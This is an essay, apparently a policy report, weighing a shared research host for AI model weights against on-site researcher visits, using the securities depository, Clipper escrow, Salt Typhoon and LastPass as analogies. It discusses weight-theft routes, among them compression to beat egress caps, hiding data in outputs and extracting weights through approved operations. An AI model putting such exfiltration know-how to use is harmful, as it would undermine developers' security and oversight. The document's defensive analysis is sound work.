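|---|---|---|
| Central Certificate Service, then DTC | From 1968 | Fewer certificates in transit |
| Justice Department teams against organised crime | By 1970 | More risk of arrest |
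| Protection for customers of failed brokers | From the end of 1970 | Little, because it only compensates customers |
| National register of stolen certificates | From 1977 | Stolen paper harder to sell or borrow against |
| Tax law favouring municipal bonds registered to a named owner | July 1983 | Fewer new bonds that any holder could cash |

The depository also gets too much credit for ending the paperwork crisis. Late deliveries fell from $4.12 billion in December 1968 to $780 million in July 1970. But the Central Certificate Service was closed to new deposits for five of those months, and trading fell by 7% in 1969. Brokers had also bought computers, and the exchange had begun penalising firms that delivered late.

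US Treasury securities moved to a separate ledger at the Federal Reserve. According to the New York Fed, so many bearer bonds (which belong to whoever holds them) disappeared in transit that insurers threatened in 1970–71 to stop covering them, and this made the Fed expand its system faster. In 1973 Treasury bills worth $15.3 million vanished from a locked and guarded room at Chase Manhattan Bank during business hours, a theft that moving less paper through the streets wouldn't have prevented.

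Paper certificates still in use continued to be lost and stolen. In 1990 the SEC reported that $2.6 billion in certificates had been lost or stolen, according to GAO's *SEC Leadership Needed to Further Automate Securities Transfers* (1991). That doesn't mean theft had grown since Mitchell's speech, because firms now had to report missing certificates and many more securities existed. The SEC's auditors later found that checks against the stolen-certificate register had fallen from 8 million in 1999 to 4.7 million in 2003, which they attributed to fewer certificates changing hands.

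The depository very probably reduced theft in transit, because messengers couldn't steal certificates that stayed in its vault. These figures don't show how large the reduction was.

### The flooded vault

In late October 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded the basements of DTCC's headquarters at 55 Water Street in lower Manhattan with seawater. Staff had sealed the 10,000-square-foot vault before they left, but the water got in. Claims Journal (2012) reported about 1.3 million soaked securities, while DTCC's later account gives more than 1.7 million. The flood also forced about 2,300 employees out of the building.

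Nobody lost their shares because the certificates got wet. DTCC stopped accepting and releasing certificates, but its deadlines for completing trades stayed the same, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *DTCC Post-Superstorm Sandy Update*. The soaked certificates were a "very small percentage" of the $39.5 trillion in securities that the depository held, nearly all of which were electronic. DTC had opened a backup site outside Manhattan in 1998, with computers that could take over within an hour and space for more than 800 staff.

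A flood would matter less at a research host than at DTC. Experiments would stop, perhaps for months, but the developers would still have their own weights and could send new copies. DTC kept a second copy of its ledger elsewhere, but a second copy of the weights would give thieves another target. A research host should probably keep no backups of the weights and accept the delay after a disaster.

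### Rules a shared host could copy

In October 1975 the stock exchange sold about 39% of DTC. It offered stock to banks and other outside users in proportion to their use of the depository, and a year later brokers gained the right to buy stock directly. By the end of the decade 55 organisations had bought stock, including 28 brokers and dealers and 22 banks.

AI developers might similarly refuse to deposit weights unless they had a say in how the host guarded them. Owning the host would give them that say and a right to inspect. But DTC's owners were also its main customers, while a research host's users would include outsiders looking for faults in the owners' products. Developers that controlled the whole host could turn away research they didn't like. They could instead run only its security, with an independent board approving the experiments.

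Brokers also had a reason to cooperate that developers lack. Every trade has two sides, so even a well-run broker suffered when a rival couldn't deliver the stock it had sold. Each new member therefore made the depository more useful to the others. A developer gains little when a rival deposits a model, apart from paying a smaller share of the cost of guards.

Dividing that bill fairly could take repeated negotiation. The stolen-certificate register charges larger firms more, but in 2004 the SEC's auditors found that its size bands hadn't changed since 1977. A broker with $25.1 million in revenue paid the same as one with $500 million, and some members thought they were subsidising bigger competitors. A research host could avoid this by reviewing its fees every year.

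DTC had several supervisors. New York State chartered it as a trust company, it joined the Federal Reserve System, and a 1975 law made the SEC its main regulator. Before DTC opened, the SEC had reviewed its rules and insisted on changes to its membership conditions. A research host could submit to similar supervision, though some agency would first need the authority and technical staff to provide it.

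The industry relied heavily on insurance against theft. Insurers reimbursed banks and brokers for securities stolen from them and for stolen securities they had bought in good faith. That gave insurers a reason to demand better security, and their threat to withdraw cover had an effect. A host could insure model weights too, but weights have no market price, and a payment to the developer wouldn't help people harmed by a thief's use of the model.

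### Cancelling what thieves take

A company that issues registered shares can refuse to recognise a stolen certificate and give the owner a replacement. This works only if people check the certificates they are offered. The SEC's auditors noted that even cancelled certificates kept returning to the market, where they were used to defraud banks, brokers and individuals. Still, a stolen certificate is useful to a thief only if somebody else accepts it, whereas a thief can run stolen weights on his own computers without anyone accepting them as genuine.

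Bearer bonds are a closer match because they carry no owner's name. In the early 1980s DTC began accepting large numbers of municipal bonds, most in bearer form, and built a separate vault for them in Garden City, Long Island, using 9,000 tons of concrete. By the end of the decade it held 20.6 million bearer certificates and 6.9 million registered ones, together worth $750 billion. DTC's history mentions no theft from the vault, though a company might leave that out of its own history.

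Garden City is therefore some evidence that competitors can safely pool things that are hard to cancel. But staff can discover that a bond is missing by counting, and a count wouldn't reveal that someone had copied the weights. Congress also reduced the problem by denying tax-exempt status to most new municipal bonds unless they were registered. Developers can't make an ordinary file of weights depend on a register in the same way.

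The earlier contest model gives a rough estimate of how much cancellation would help. With a defence of 50 against an attack effort of 5, a shared host's expected loss was 0.45 models a year. If depositors could somehow cancel nine tenths of what thieves took, that would fall to 0.045. To get the same reduction from security alone, the host would have to cut the chance of a break-in from 9.1% to 0.9%, which would take a defence of 545, almost eleven times as much.

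## Key escrow and the argument that access for third parties creates a target

A research host would hold weights only so that outsiders could use them, whereas the stock depository held certificates because their owners needed somewhere to keep them. In that respect the host resembles key escrow, in which a trusted party keeps copies of people's encryption keys so that the police can read their messages when a court allows it. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have argued that such a store endangers everyone whose keys are in it. This is the best-known form of the argument that keeping valuable things in one place creates a target.

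### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would scramble phone calls but leave the government a way to unscramble them (White House, 1993). The government adopted the design as a voluntary standard in February 1994. It named NIST and a division of the Treasury to hold the keys.

Neither agency alone had a usable key. Each chip's key was 80 bits long, and each agency stored one of two 80-bit components, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). If the government had instead cut the key in half, a thief with one half would have had only about a trillion possibilities left to try. Knowing one full-length component was no help in finding the key, according to a description circulated by Godwin (1994) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

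With every call, the chip sent a block of data containing its identifying number and the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's own key. Police with a court order would read the number, get both agencies' components, combine them into the chip's key, and use it to recover the key for the call. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The running cost is more than $30 million a year in today's money, about what a 100-person SL4 team would cost at the salaries assumed earlier.

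The division between agencies was incomplete because both key components went into each chip in a single programming session. One member of the public warned that the second agent could read the first agent's component. NIST acknowledged that the chip's designers hadn't planned for two-party control and said administrative rules would have to provide it.

A thief who got into the place where staff programmed the chips might have obtained both key components, however well each agency guarded its own. Bybit's approvers had a similar weak point because they all relied on the same screen.

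Nearly all the comments NIST received from companies and individuals opposed the standard, though EFF had collected most of them. By 1996 the proposal was dead, according to EFF, and the cryptographer Matt Blaze had shown that the chip was flawed. His attack let users keep the encryption while defeating the wiretap, but it didn't give anyone the stored keys.

### Why a store of keys is dangerous

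The US government kept looking for other forms of escrow. In response, eleven specialists, including Blaze, wrote a joint report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). A second edition (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) answered their critics. In 2015, after the FBI's director and the British prime minister had asked for access to encrypted messages, the same eleven specialists and four others wrote *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

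Their best-known point is that a collection of keys is worth more than any single key in it, so more attackers will find it worth attacking. Some escrow designs also protected every customer's keys with one master key, and a thief who stole that could read everything. An insider could do the same for money or under blackmail. An escrow agent might also go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor while still holding the keys. Either could happen to a research host, so depositors would want a contract that requires it to delete their weights before any sale.

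Keys that must be released quickly are also hard to guard. US rules in the 1990s gave an escrow agent two hours, day or night, to answer a request for a key, and requests might have come from more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies. Each time, the agent's staff would have had to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then find the key and send it securely. If something looked odd, they might have had no time to investigate. Abelson and colleagues added in 2015 that rapid access makes it impractical to keep keys offline or divide them among several holders, as security engineers normally would with secrets this valuable.

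Complexity adds to the risks of key escrow, because each new feature can interact with the others in ways nobody has tested. By 1998, people had found weaknesses in most escrow proposals, including those designed by the NSA, which Abelson and colleagues thought might be the world's most advanced cryptographic organisation.

The key escrow argument is mostly an argument against giving third parties any access. Critics complained that the 1997 report assumed one enormous escrow centre. Abelson and colleagues replied that the risks come from what governments wanted escrow to do, and would arise with one centre or many. If the same reasoning applies to weights, it counts against five separate hosts as well as a shared one. Only the point about valuable collections helps to decide between separate and shared hosting.

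### How good their evidence was

The 2015 paper gives cases in which people abused access built for the police. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, somebody tapped the phones of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, through a wiretapping feature in a switch at Vodafone Greece. Vodafone hadn't bought the feature, which came with an upgrade, and had no tools to audit its use. The taps were discovered only because some text messages weren't delivered. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. When the NSA tested phone switches built to allow lawful wiretaps, it found security problems in every one.

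These cases are good evidence that access features create weaknesses that people exploit. They are weaker evidence about the risk of storing secrets in one place, because the Greek and Italian spies misused phone equipment rather than stealing keys from a central store. The closest case in the paper is the US Office of Personnel Management, which held staff records for many federal agencies and lost them to hackers. Abelson and colleagues blame its insecure infrastructure. Nobody knows whether the agencies would have lost fewer records by keeping their own.

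The US never built escrow on the scale the government wanted, so we can't compare its rate of break-ins with the rate at ordinary companies. The claim that a large store of keys would attract the strongest attackers is therefore a prediction, though a reasonable one, and North Korean hackers' thefts of cryptocurrency support it. The cryptographers also left the benefits of escrow out of their 1997 analysis and said that others would have to weigh them.

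### Slow access, divided keys and signing keys

The cryptographers accepted that small recovery systems can work. In 1998 they wrote that such systems aren't difficult to build and that many organisations already had similar arrangements. A company might keep a spare key in a bank's safe deposit box, and a supervisor who knows the staff can tell who is entitled to ask for it. But they thought nobody could safely build a system that was fast, secret and universal.

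This leaves room for deliberately slow escrow. An agent could keep its keys offline, require two organisations to release them, and take a week over each request. Abelson and colleagues estimate that dividing a key at least doubles the agents' costs, and the system that reassembles it becomes a new weak point. But the delay might be acceptable if most requests can wait. A researcher studying how a model represents deception can usually wait a week, unlike police chasing a kidnapper.

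Supporters of escrow also point out that technology companies already guard comparable secrets. A phone maker has a signing key, a secret number it uses to mark its software updates as genuine. Anyone who stole it might make malicious software look genuine on every phone the company had sold. If the company can protect that key, it could perhaps protect an escrow key too.

Companies don't always keep their signing keys safe. The malware Stuxnet and Duqu 2 used signing keys issued to legitimate companies, and in 2023 Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read government email. Replacing a stolen signing key limits the damage, but a developer can't withdraw stolen weights. A small team can also keep a signing key in storage until there is an update to sign, while an escrow agent would have to answer requests all day.

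The closest comparison to a research host's copy of the weights is the developer's own copy. If OpenAI can protect its models from theft, then such protection is possible, but a smaller organisation that admits visitors might not be able to provide it.

A US National Academies committee heard three proposals for reducing the risks of government access to encrypted data. It was not asked to judge them, but it used them to develop the eight questions in its report, *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). The questions cover whether the access would work at the speed and scale its supporters want; how it would affect security, privacy, commerce and relations with other countries; who would pay; whether it fits existing law; and whether anyone could oversee it effectively. The committee concluded that adding access always weakens security to some degree, and that the extra risk depends on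 the details and is difficult to quantify.

Whether access would work deserves more attention in the debate about research hosts. A host could become so restrictive that interpretability researchers gave up on it, as they might under the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding. Thieves could still steal its copy of the weights, so depositors would be taking a risk for very little research.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

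In 2024 the US disclosed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies. A 1994 law called CALEA requires these companies to build their networks so that agencies with court orders can tap calls. The hackers breached at least nine large phone and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to Gallagher (2026), *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*.

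On 13 November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied some of the data that American police and investigators had sought under court orders. The copied data could reveal whom the police were watching. The agencies didn't say that the hackers had controlled the wiretap systems or started taps of their own.

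ASIS International, an association of security professionals, listed the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered surveillance among what the hackers had obtained. It also reported that the FBI wouldn't say whether they had reached classified material. A US official declined to specify which foreign intelligence surveillance systems the hackers had accessed, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that officials thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information, not only surveillance data.

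Later accounts are mostly about how the hackers got in. They exploited flaws in Fortinet equipment and Cisco routers, according to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*, which covers a congressional investigation published in August 2026. The investigation found that unregulated links between phone networks and data centres may also have let them in. In November, Gallagher revealed that a 2022 report for CISA had warned that attackers could easily compromise US phone networks from anywhere in the world. None of these accounts attributes the break-in to the wiretap systems. CALEA seems to have put sensitive records inside networks that were already easy to attack.

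Salt Typhoon also weakens the case for separate hosts. Each phone company ran its own network, and the same group still got into at least nine of them. It isn't public how many of the nine lost wiretap information. Separate hosts that bought the same routers would also share those routers' flaws.

A more recent break-in involved a central store. In February 2026 the FBI noticed suspicious activity on one of its networks. A source said the bureau uses the system to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants, according to Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*. In April the FBI confirmed that it had classed the intrusion as a "major incident". The system held records of calls and internet activity, though not their content, and personal details of people under investigation, according to Thomas (2026), *FBI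 Warns Congress*. The intruders got in through an outside vendor.

Several news outlets named China as the suspect, but the FBI hadn't said publicly how much the intruders took or how long they were inside, and any link to Salt Typhoon was unclear. The two cases are strong evidence that capable attackers can reach records of this kind. They don't show that a central store is more likely to be robbed than scattered ones, since hackers succeeded against both.

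### How much use a research host would get

The strongest objections to escrow were about its scale, and a research host could be far smaller.

| | Escrow as the US government wanted it in the 1990s | A small research host (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask for access | Over 17,000 US agencies, and foreign ones | 20 vetted teams |
| Time to answer | Two hours, day or night | Days or weeks |
| Whether the owner knows | No | Yes, and it can watch |
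| What the store holds | Keys for millions of users | Five developers' models |
| What a thief also needs | The encrypted messages | Computing power and the model's architecture |
| When the secret is in use | When a request arrives | Whenever an experiment runs |

Suppose staff wrongly approve one request in 10,000. An escrow agent that handles 10,000 requests a year would have a 63% chance of wrongly releasing at least one key that year. A host that makes 20 decisions a year about which teams to admit would have a 0.2% chance of admitting the wrong one. The host's staff could also spend weeks on each decision, so their error rate should be lower. The developers would know about every project and could object to any that looked suspicious, whereas escrow agents had to hide releases from the people whose keys they held.

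The comparison is less favourable once a team has been let in. If 20 teams each run 50 experiments a day for 250 days, the host runs 250,000 experiments on the weights a year. No human can spend a week checking each one, so software has to do most of the checking, which raises the earlier concern about complexity again. Most experiments would release only a few measurements, so a single mistake should do much less damage than releasing a key. But a flaw that let a program escape its limits could expose a whole model.

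Offline storage therefore helps a research host less than it would help an escrow agent. An escrowed key can stay in a safe until a court order arrives, and most would never leave it. A research host can also keep models offline while nobody is studying them, but the popular ones would be loaded and running nearly every day.

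## Designs that keep one break-in from taking every developer's weights

A research host can limit how much a thief gets from one break-in, even when popular models run nearly every day. It can give each developer separate rooms and staff, let developers keep their own decryption keys, restrict how much data leaves the building, or keep each model for only a few months.

### A separate compartment for each depositor

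One design gives each depositor a separate locked room within a shared perimeter. Each room has its own machines, its own network, and administrators who can't enter the other rooms. The weight enclaves in the SL5 draft could serve as the rooms. If a researcher approved to study one model takes over the machine it runs on, he finds no other developer's weights there.

Anthropic already requires a weaker form of separation from the companies that host Claude. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "logical separation" among the controls these partners must have, along with audit logs and protection against insiders. Logical separation usually means barriers in software, which don't require separate rooms.

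Suppose each of five depositors adds one route into the host, and thieves have a 1% chance of getting in through each route in a given year. The systems they all share add a sixth route with the same risk. Without internal barriers, any of the six routes leads to all five models, so the chance of total loss is 5.9% a year and the expected number of models stolen is 0.29. Perfect barriers between the rooms reduce the chance of total loss to about 1% and expected thefts to 0.10. Strengthening the rooms further can't reduce the chance of total loss, because the remaining 1% comes from the shared systems.

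Those systems differ in how dangerous they are. A shared power supply mostly puts the research at risk, since a blackout would stop experiments but wouldn't give anyone the weights. Shared guards are a bigger risk, because a bribed guard might open several rooms in one night. The management software is probably the worst, because whoever controls it may have administrator access to every room. Bybit's approvers failed together because they relied on the same outside software, and five separate teams of administrators could fail in the same way if they share management software.

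Using different products is a partial remedy. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every network link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. A host could likewise run different management software for different depositors. But according to the government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on, variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. The host's staff would also have to learn and update several products, which would reduce the savings from sharing.

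Strict compartments cost researchers some of the benefit of having the models in one place. Someone comparing how two models represent the same idea would like both sets of activations on one machine, but she has to export measurements from each room and compare them elsewhere. The host could provide another room for this, holding measurements but no weights, though the depositors would have to agree on what could go into it.

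### Keys that stay with the depositor

A developer can also encrypt its weights before sending them and keep the key, so the host stores a file it can't read. The Clipper chip's designers divided each key between two agencies for a similar reason.

The weights have to be decrypted for the model to run, and confidential computing is meant to keep the host from seeing them. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip. Before an experiment starts, the chip uses that key to sign a report of the software it is running, a step called attestation. The developer's server checks the report against a list of approved software and, if it matches, sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read. The chip decrypts the weights in its own protected memory and encrypts any data it passes to the rest of the machine. A large model runs on many chips, so the chips must also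 encrypt what they send one another.

If a developer keeps the key to its encrypted weights, a thief who steals a drive or finds an old backup can't read them, and neither can a host administrator who copies the stored file. The developer can also end access by refusing to release the key, and it could require a person to approve each release. Anthropic already requires any employee who needs access to weights to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. At a shared host, the second person could work for the developer that owns the weights.

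The protection is weakest against people with physical access to the machines. Findings from 2025 and 2026 indicate that they can defeat some commercial versions of confidential computing. The host's technicians have that access, and anyone who bribes them can gain it through them. Depositor-held keys therefore reduce the need to trust the host's staff but don't remove it.

Attestation also proves only which software is running. If an approved research tool has a flaw that leaks weights, the chip will correctly report the approved tool and the developer will send the key. A researcher might also combine approved operations to extract data, a weakness that current chips don't address. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defenses. A chip could check the order of the tasks it receives, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Or the host could allow only larger, fixed programs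 that someone has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. The second option doesn't require chip makers' help, but it gives researchers less freedom.

All five depositors would probably use the same model of chip, so a flaw in that chip would affect all five. So would a flaw in the software that checks attestations and releases keys, if they all buy it from one supplier.

The main drawback for researchers is delay. Every developer whose model a tool accesses has to approve each new version of the tool before releasing a key. Charnock and colleagues point out that similar secure enclaves still need all parties to be online at once, so an outage at a developer could stop work at the host.

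### What happened at LastPass

The password manager LastPass kept all its customers' vaults in one company's storage, each locked with a separate key. The key depends on a master password that never leaves the customer's device, so LastPass can't open the vaults.

In August 2022 a hacker stole source code and technical information from LastPass through an employee's work laptop in Europe. The material helped in a second attack, on a senior engineer's personal laptop in the United States. The hacker took the engineer's credentials and keys and used them to open some of the company's storage, according to The Record's *UK fines LastPass £1.2 million for data breach affecting 1.6 million people*. One engineer's access therefore exposed a very large number of customers.

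The hacker copied backups of about 30 million LastPass vaults. The vaults' most sensitive contents were encrypted, but other data was easier to read, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and stored website addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Fines LastPass £1.2m After 2022 Breach*. The breach affected about 1.6 million people in the UK alone. The country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined LastPass £1,228,283 in November 2025.

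The ICO found no evidence that the hacker had decrypted customers' passwords, and credited the fact that master passwords stayed on customers' devices (*Password manager provider fined*, 2025). But customers seem to have lost cryptocurrency later. TRM Labs traced $28 million stolen between 2024 and early 2025, and another $7 million in September 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Experts Trace $35m in Stolen Crypto to LastPass Breach*). Some customers' vaults had contained seed phrases, the 12 or 24 words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet. TRM Labs thinks the thieves guessed weak master passwords on their own computers, where they could keep trying for years.

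That link is an inference. TRM Labs matched the movement of stolen coins to the known pattern of the breach but didn't connect the thefts to individual LastPass accounts, according to TechRadar's *Historic LastPass breach enabling cryptocurrency theft, investigation reveals*. In December 2024, an independent investigator, ZachXBT, had attributed a $12.38 million theft to the breach, and TRM's total may include some of that amount. The regulator's finding doesn't contradict either attribution, because guessing passwords on a private computer leaves no trace in LastPass's records.

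LastPass customers with strong master passwords were probably safe even though the thief had their vaults. A hypothetical thief who can test 100,000 passwords a second would need at most 28 hours to try the ten billion most likely ones, but far longer than the age of the universe to try every possible 128-bit key. An AI developer can use a random, machine-generated key of that length because nobody has to remember it. This would avoid the weak passwords that seem to have cost LastPass customers money.

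But a strong key has to stay secret for as long as the stolen file is worth reading. When a LastPass customer changed her master password after the breach, the old password still opened the thief's copy of her vault. Similarly, if thieves copied an encrypted model from a host, they could decrypt it with a key stolen from the developer two years later. The host should also encrypt its records of which models it holds and who studies them, because the unencrypted website addresses in the LastPass vaults may have helped thieves choose which vaults to attack.

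The LastPass breach is good evidence that depositor-held keys protect models in storage, but it is not evidence about models in use. A research host has to decrypt the models to run them, while LastPass could provide its service without decrypting any customer's vault.

### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data can protect a running model even if a thief controls the machine it runs on. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its network.

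A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it out of a facility takes about 185 days if outbound traffic is capped at 1 megabit a second, and less than two days if the cap is 100 megabits. Copying out five such models from behind one cap takes five times as long, so pooling seems to help against a thief who wants all five, but not against one who wants a single model and can use the whole connection for it.

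| Cap on outgoing data | Time to take one model | Time to take all five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second, shared by all models | 1.9 days | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second, shared by all models | 185 days | 926 days |
| 1 megabit a second for each model | 185 days | 185 days |
| 0.2 megabits a second for each model | 926 days | 926 days |

The last arrangement allows the same total as the second, but no model can use another's share. Stealing a single model therefore takes five times as long, and stealing all five is no easier. This restricts researchers when one model is busy and the others are idle.

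Slow theft also gives staff time to notice. If they have a 1% chance of noticing on any given day, a thief has a 16% chance of going undetected for 185 days and less than a 0.01% chance of going undetected for 926 days.

A thief could shorten these times by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days. If a thief could shrink the file to a sixteenth of its size, 185 days would become less than 12, and his chance of finishing unnoticed would rise to 89%. The host would have to cut the cap to a sixteenth of its level to restore the original delay. A thief might also settle for part of a model. It would probably be worth much less than the whole, but someone with enough computing power might be able to retrain the missing part.

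The cap also has to be low relative to the model's size. Thiergart and colleagues say the defence assumes that models are much larger than the results people need to export, and that a site where this isn't true needs other controls. At the 1-megabit cap, a thief could send out a 20-gigabyte model in under two days. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, which is one reason to combine it with encrypted storage.

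A research host can set a much lower cap than a commercial service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that companies serving models to the public often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out. A cap of 1 megabit a second allows 10.8 gigabytes a day, or about 11 megabytes for each of the 1,000 daily experiments assumed earlier, which is plenty for a table of results.

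The connection is too slow to export many raw activations. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers per token. The activations for a single 1,000-token prompt would total about 3.3 gigabytes and take more than seven hours to send, even using the whole connection. Researchers would have to do most of their analysis inside the host and export only the conclusions. That is workable when they know what to look for, but harder when they are exploring an unfamiliar model.

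Rinberg and colleagues propose a further check, because a thief who controls a server can hide stolen data in ordinary-looking answers. A second, isolated server calculates how likely the model was to produce each answer and flags the ones that don't fit. They estimate that this would increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. They tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. The check also doesn't cover a program that is supposed to reveal weights. If a researcher's approved experiment leaked them, the second server would get the same result and flag nothing.

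Among the leading developers, Anthropic has made the clearest public claim to cap outgoing bandwidth where it keeps its weights. In May 2025 it described these controls as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected eventually to set limits so low that stealing weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes "restricted egress by default" for the machines that run models and limits on how fast staff can query unreleased ones, but it doesn't give a cap based on the size of the weights. OpenAI later added weight protection and tighter network restrictions for GPT-6 Astra, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) instead stresses reducing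 the number of people who can reach weights on their own, with staff doing their normal work through secured interfaces.

### Shorter deposits and older models

Keeping a model in the facility for less time reduces the risk of theft, as with the government's 30-day access to new models. A model deposited for 90 days a year is exposed for about a quarter as long as one left there all year, so a 2% annual risk falls to about 0.5%.

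Five deposits of 73 days each would fill the year without overlapping, so the host would never hold more than one model at a time. But researchers could never work on two models at once, and a spy already inside could still steal each model in turn.

Short deposits work well with the other designs. A thief limited to 1 megabit a second would need 185 days to copy an uncompressed 2-terabyte model, so he couldn't finish during a 90-day deposit. Depositor-held keys make it easier to end a deposit. If the host only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, the developer can make any forgotten backup useless by destroying the key. Destroying the key doesn't help if someone has already copied the weights from a running machine.

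Ninety days is long compared with current safety testing. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluations that range from under a week to more than 20 working days, and report that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But other researchers need to return to a model after its deposit has ended. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication depends on lasting access to the same version, even after the developer has replaced it.

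Older models could meet that need, and they are less attractive to steal. Rinberg and colleagues note that a theft that takes months or years may produce a model no longer worth having. A host could therefore keep old models for long studies and accept new ones only for short visits. Work on replication would lose little, but anyone looking for dangerous abilities before a model's release would still need the newest models.

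### Researchers as a way in

The designs above work best when people need very little from the model. Customers need text, which developers can compress or limit in length. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by letting the most capable models answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply. An interpretability researcher needs to read numbers inside the model and wants to change some of them, so she can't work through such a narrow channel.

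A wider interface can reveal weights that nobody is allowed to read directly. Someone who can set the input to part of a model and read its output can gradually work out the weights in between. The host could limit how often a team does this, but each experiment may look reasonable, and ordinary research involves many similar measurements. The cap on outgoing data helps here because the host doesn't have to tell honest requests from dishonest ones, but it works only if the host counts everything a team exports over the whole project.

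Shah and colleagues' plan to secure the interfaces relies on staff doing standard kinds of work. Researchers invent new kinds of work, so the host would have to keep widening its interface or turn projects away. Letting people retrain models adds another risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can retrain models and inspect safety filters learn how to bypass the safeguards. That knowledge is compact enough to leave under any cap on outgoing data.

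Each new team also adds people who might steal weights or be blackmailed into helping a thief. Suppose the host admits 20 teams of five, and each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one person does is then about 1% a year. With 100 teams, it is nearly 5%. Vetting can lower these risks, but it can't rule out people whose circumstances change after they are admitted.

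If a researcher is approved to use one of five models, good barriers between them keep him from reaching the other four. The barriers don't help much if he is comparing all five, because he has legitimate access to each. The host could let him use only one model at a time, with a temporary account that closes before the next one opens. Charnock and colleagues list expiring accounts among the safeguards that other industries use, along with escorts, personnel screening and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them.

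### Doing the work at the developer's premises

The best shared design would combine these measures. Each model would have its own machines, administrators and low cap, the depositor would hold the key and approve its release, and new models would stay for no more than a few months. This would be much safer than keeping five companies' files in one room, but it would still have to be weighed against sending researchers to the developers.

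In the worked example near the start, each developer had a 4% chance of theft at home, and adding a shared host raised the total to 5.92%. Limiting deposits to 90 days would reduce that total to about 4.5%. Year-round visits by researchers raised a developer's risk from 4% to 5%, but limiting those visits to 90 days would reduce it to about 4.25%. A host with 90-day deposits is therefore safer than year-round visits, but slightly riskier than visits with the same limit.

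The same is true of most of the other designs. A developer can put visitors in a separate room, on machines that hold only the model they are studying, with a low cap on outgoing data. It doesn't have to trust another organisation's technicians with its chips, and a break-in at its research room can't directly expose the other four companies' models. Visits would be more dangerous than pooling only if the developer let researchers onto its ordinary network, or if its own security was much worse than the host's.

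Visits have other drawbacks. Five developers have to build five rooms and supervise the people in them, and Charnock and colleagues warn that giving outsiders more access could strain companies' staff. A researcher who visits all five has to learn five systems, and may unintentionally carry knowledge of one company's methods to the next. The company whose product she is testing also supervises her work, and could delay her or fix only the weaknesses it sees her look for. A shared host could give her more independence and a common set of tools, which would help the research but wouldn't make the weights harder to steal.

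Some developers might still be safer with a host. A small company may lack a secure room and staff to supervise visitors, while a large one can probably provide both. Thieves are also likely to want the large company's weights most, so the developers with the most valuable models have the least security to gain from depositing them.
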